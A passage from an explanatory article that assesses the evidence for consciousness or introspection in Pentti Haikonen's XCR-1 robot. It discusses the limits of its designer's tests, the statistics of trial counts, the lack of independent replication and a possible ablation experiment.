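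Butlin describes another way to avoid the gaming problem, which is to look for mechanisms that neuroscientific theories associate with consciousness in humans. This might count somewhat in the XCR-1's favour, since its modules broadcast to one another. But Butlin notes that studies of humans and other primates don't seem to show how closely a machine's mechanisms would have to resemble the brain's. These studies can't settle whether broadcasting between a few very simple modules is a minimal form of what happens in the brain or merely has the same name.

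### One robot and its designer

Haikonen designed, built and tested the XCR-1 and interpreted the results. In his 2011 description, he calls the initial tests promising and refers readers to demonstration videos, but he doesn't give the number of trials, the error rates or a comparison with a robot whose feedback loops were disconnected.

For some claims this doesn't matter much. A single working robot is enough to show that a machine without a processor can recognize a few words, grip an object and change its behaviour after a blow. Who built the robot also matters less here, since anyone watching could see it do these things.

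Showing that the teaching experiment works reliably would take many trials. Even if it succeeded ten times out of ten, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in four. Haikonen would need about sixty successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in twenty. He would also need tests with many more words and objects to show that the architecture could scale.

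No one appears to have published a replication or an independent build of the XCR-1. Pipitone and colleagues gave Pepper robots inner speech, but used programs with a different architecture. For their 2021 experiment on trust, they simplified that architecture so that the same event would produce the same dialogue for every participant. Two outside engineers, Markku Åberg and Arto Rantala of VTT, have worked on hardware neurons and gave a talk called "Neuron Microchips" at the workshop that Conscious Robots listed. But a working chip would test only a component of Haikonen's architecture.

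The small robot should be fairly cheap to replicate, since it uses ordinary electronic parts. Another team could cut the feedback loops one at a time to see which abilities disappeared, and publish its failures as well as its successes. If the robot did just as well without the loops, Haikonen would lose his main reason for saying that it introspects.
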